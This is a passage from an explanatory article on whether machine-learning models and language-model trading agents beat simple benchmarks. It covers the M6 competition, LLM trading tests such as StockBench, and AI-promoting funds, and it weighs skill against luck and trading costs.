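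For each asset, a team gave the probabilities that its return over the next four weeks would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets. The organisers computed running totals of these probabilities from the bottom fifth up, did the same for the outcome (1 for the fifth where the asset finished and 0 for the others), and averaged the squared differences. If a team gives 20% to every fifth and the asset finishes in the top one, the running totals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the forecast and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the outcome, so the score is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 0)/5 = 0.24. If the asset finishes in the middle fifth, the same forecast scores 0.08. Lower scores are better, and the benchmark was 0.16, the average score from always giving 20% to every fifth.

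Each team chose how much of every asset to buy or sell short, and its investment score was the portfolio's return divided by its standard deviation. The benchmark held all 100 assets in equal amounts. The score ignored trading costs.

| Result over the whole contest | Teams | Share of the 163 |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts than the benchmark | 38 | 23.3% |
| Better portfolio than the benchmark | 47 | 28.8% |
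| Both | 11 | 6.7% |

Of the teams, 23.3% beat the forecasting benchmark, 28.8% beat the portfolio benchmark and 6.7% beat both, which is the share expected if forecasting and portfolio performance were unrelated (23.3% × 28.8% = 6.7%). Among the 138 teams that made their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. Makridakis and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.7 among the top 20% of teams by combined rank. This is weak evidence of a link, because they selected those teams afterwards using the same two scores, and the correlation among the top 5% was only 0.12.

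One likely reason is that a team could improve its forecast score without knowing which way any price would go. Suppose half the assets are volatile and finish in each fifth, from lowest to highest, 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% of the time, while the quiet half finish there 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of the time. A team that knew only this would average a score of 0.155, which is 3.1% better than the benchmark. The 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by at most 2.2%, so their whole gain could have come from recognising volatile assets, which isn't enough to decide whether to buy or sell.

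Teams also made little use of their own forecasts. Even the 15 best investors among teams whose portfolios followed their forecasts did not put more money into the assets they forecast most accurately. Many entrants lost interest. Only 26 of the 163 teams updated their entry all 12 times, and 39 submitted just once.

Luck is the other reason. The investment score was the total return over the contest divided by the standard deviation of daily returns. Dividing it by 15.5, the square root of about 240 trading days, gives roughly a yearly Sharpe ratio. The benchmark's ratio was 0.03, and the 148 teams with their own portfolios averaged −0.22. Sixteen teams scored above 6.4, which Makridakis and colleagues describe as a notable improvement on the benchmark. That score is a ratio of about 0.41, which a trader with no skill exceeds in one year out of three. The teams' ratios had a standard deviation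 of 0.63, while luck alone gives the ratios of independent one-year portfolios a standard deviation of 1. The M6 portfolios overlapped, which narrows the spread, but these figures can be explained without skill.

Makridakis and colleagues accept that one year is too short to separate skill from luck. The M6 competition is good evidence that most forecasters can't beat very simple rules, even before trading costs. It is much weaker evidence that accurate forecasts are worthless to investors, because hardly any team forecast accurately enough to test this.

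### Language models as traders

Several later tests on recent data replaced networks trained on prices with language models, which read prices (and often news) and decide what to buy. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave each model $100,000 and let it trade 20 large US shares every morning from 3 March to 30 June 2025. These 82 trading days came after the training cutoffs of the main models. They averaged three runs of each model and charged no trading costs.

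Chen, Yao and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat buying and holding the 20 shares. In their results, however, buying and holding returned 0.4%, and eight of the 13 models earned more, up to 2.5%. All 13 also had a smaller maximum loss, possibly because the models started in cash just before the market fell.

The gaps are too small for either reading to mean much. If a model's return differs from the benchmark's with a standard deviation of 10% a year, luck alone will typically separate them by about 5.7 points over 82 days. The details of the test mattered more than the choice of model. Kimi-K2 returned −4.6% when it could choose from 5 shares, 3.2% with 10 and −0.5% with 30. In a second experiment, all the models did worse than buying and holding from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose.

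*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models live for 50 days on shares and prediction markets. Models that did well in one market didn't do well in the other. Over 50 days the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, so chance would produce the same pattern.

To get a longer record, *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Most of those 548 trading days came before the models' training cutoffs, so the researchers replaced company names and dates with codes to keep the models from using memorised prices. When asked to identify the shares and dates, the best model had the right share among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model recovered both share and date more than 1.5% of the time. This is a careful substitute for unseen data, but it isn't a forecast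 of the future.

Each model started with a million yuan, used only prices and trading volumes as inputs, and traded at the next day's open. Trading costs were five basis points to buy and 15 to sell. Turnover in the table is annual, and the last column is the part of the return from picking individual shares, after removing the returns from the market and from nine styles such as momentum and volatility.

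| Model | Total return | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Turnover | From picking shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 1.13 | 32 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 0.98 | 14 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 1.15 | 14 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 0.98 | 32 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 0.89 | 44 | −7.4 |
| **CSI 300 index** | 36.9% | not reported | 0 | not reported |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 0.49 | 25 | −13.7 |
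| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3% | 0.29 | 101 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 0.19 | 73 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 0.10 | 100 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −0.34 | 85 | −77.8 |

The best and worst models finished 109 points apart, but over 2.2 years neither differed reliably from the index. Qwen's information ratio of 0.48 gives a test statistic of 0.48 × √2.2 = 0.7, and at that rate it would take about 17 years of results to show that Qwen beats the index. Kimi's ratio of −0.77 gives a test statistic of −1.1. The top five could easily finish in a different order over another two years.

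The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more informative, because its likely cause would persist. The four worst models traded the most. If turnover is the multiple of the portfolio traded in a year, a turnover of 100 costs 10% to 20% a year, depending on whether purchases and sales are counted separately. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, emphasises the last column, where only one of the ten models was above zero, and only slightly. That is reasonable evidence against these models in this market, but the ten results aren't independent, because the models were all given the same prices over the same period and tended to pick similar shares.

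Zhu and colleagues also ran eighteen conventional models, which are closer to what most of the literature studies, through the same simulated market. The models were trained on data up to 2022 and tuned on 2023. Of the eight in the main results, six beat the index. A transformer returned 60.4% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.61, and an LSTM returned 43.9% with a ratio of 1.12. SFM, a recurrent network that tracks fast and slow price patterns separately, did best, returning 86.6% with a ratio of 2.02. A simple linear model returned 29.6%. The results favour networks over language models and linear formulas, at least after modest costs. But even SFM's information ratio of 0.57 is only 0.8 standard errors above zero, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how much of these returns came from investment style.

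Wang's study, from November 2026, measured luck by running the same models repeatedly. Six language models traded 56 large US shares in 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026, in 91 runs that included trading costs. Three of the models had training data that ended before 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed finished 5.2 points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026. None of the 91 runs had a significant return after adjustment for the market, company size, growth and momentum. The shares the models chose ranked on average at the 54th percentile against random shares from the same sector on the same day; a model with no skill would average the 50th.

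The two studies reached different conclusions about whether news helps the agents. In StockBench, Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news, which Chen, Yao and colleagues took to confirm that news helps. But the model's return had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across three runs, so the drop could be chance. Wang found that the agents earned as much without headlines, and this result is better supported.

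Systems with published profits have mostly faced weaker tests. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, scored eight of them on five minimum standards, such as counting trading costs and covering several kinds of market, and none met more than two. One system's 23% return on Microsoft shares fell to −22% when other researchers moved the test period slightly and included trading costs. Xia and colleagues reviewed 185 studies. Of the 80 that tested a complete trading system, only 47 reported trading costs.

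One of the eight, QuantAgents, traded Chinese and Hong Kong shares live from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.76 to 2.02. Over nine months, that gives a test statistic of at most 1.75. The CSI 300 also rose 24% within ten weeks during that period, so simply holding shares would have done well.

### Funds that use machine learning

Funds have longer records than contests and pay real costs. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a study by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, found that funds promoting their use of AI have performed neither significantly better nor significantly worse than others. The number of such funds peaked in 2023, and investors have since taken money out. ESMA's figures, as the French asset managers' association AFG (2026) presents them, cover 145 funds with about 0.1% of the assets in UCITS,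 the EU's standard type of retail fund. AI drives the strategy in only about 30% of them, or some 44 funds. The others use it as a supporting tool, for instance to suggest shares for a manager to consider.

A study of this size could miss a useful gain. Suppose AI really adds 1% a year and the difference between each fund's return and its benchmark has a standard deviation of 5%. The information ratio is then 0.2, and detecting the gain from a single fund would take 100 years of returns. If the differences have a correlation of 0.3, the 44 funds are equivalent to about three independent ones, which would still need over 30 years. The result does rule out AI funds earning anything like the returns in many backtests, because a strategy with an information ratio of 2 would have been detectable within a year or two.

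The most successful firms may not appear in such data, because private hedge funds don't have to publish their returns. Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, runs a public tournament in which outsiders submit market predictions. It now manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*, published on 2 December 2026. The article gives no returns, and a fund's assets can grow through new deposits as well as profits. Numerai plans to close its main fund to new investors at $1 billion. The limit makes sense if price impact would use up a larger fund's gains, though the firm may have other reasons.

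### Did the edge fade, or was it never there?

An edge can disappear because other traders find it and compete it away, because the market changes, or because the strategy grows too large. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, which beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin from 1965 to 2002 but showed no significant advantage from 2003 to 2022. They suggest that other investors copied Buffett's methods and that the portfolio's size may have hurt its returns. A strategy found by searching many models also looks worse on new data, as the comparison of 888 backtested algorithms with their later results showed, but such a strategy never had an edge.

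A fall in profits alone can't separate the two. Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 in the ten years before publication and 0.5 in the ten years after. The standard error of the difference is √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.45, so even with twenty years of data, the drop is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. The test of TLOB's network on Intel shares compared just two days, which is much weaker evidence.

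Some other checks can help:

- Use the gap before publication. If a researcher's data end in 2018 and the paper appears at the end of 2021, a lucky rule should fail from January 2019, while a rule that competition kills should work until about 2021. For one strategy the standard error over those three years is 0.58, which is too large. For the average of 50 independent strategies it is 0.08.
- Go backwards. Run the unchanged rule on years before the original sample and on other countries. A lucky rule should earn nothing there. A real pattern that traders later removed should be at least as strong in the older data.
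- Compare cheap and expensive shares. Competition should remove the profit first where trading is cheap, and leave about as much as it costs to trade elsewhere. An edge that was only luck has no reason to follow trading costs.
- Retrain the network. If a version trained on recent data makes money and the old version doesn't, the pattern has changed. If neither does, retraining alone can't tell whether the pattern has gone or never existed.

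The first check can mislead when traders discover a pattern on their own. They probably did so with the short-term reversal behind Fischer and Krauss's LSTM, and the model's profits had mostly disappeared years before publication.

It is also uncertain whether anyone could have earned the LSTM's early profits, because the effect of a test error can fade too. Part of the profits may have come from recorded closing prices bouncing between the bid and the ask. Until 2001 most US shares traded in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 12.5 basis points on a $50 share. The exchanges then switched to cents, which cut the step to 2 basis points and made the bounce smaller. To measure how much of the early profit was real, a researcher would need to rerun the strategy on bid and ask quotes from the 1990s, buying at the ask and selling at the bid.
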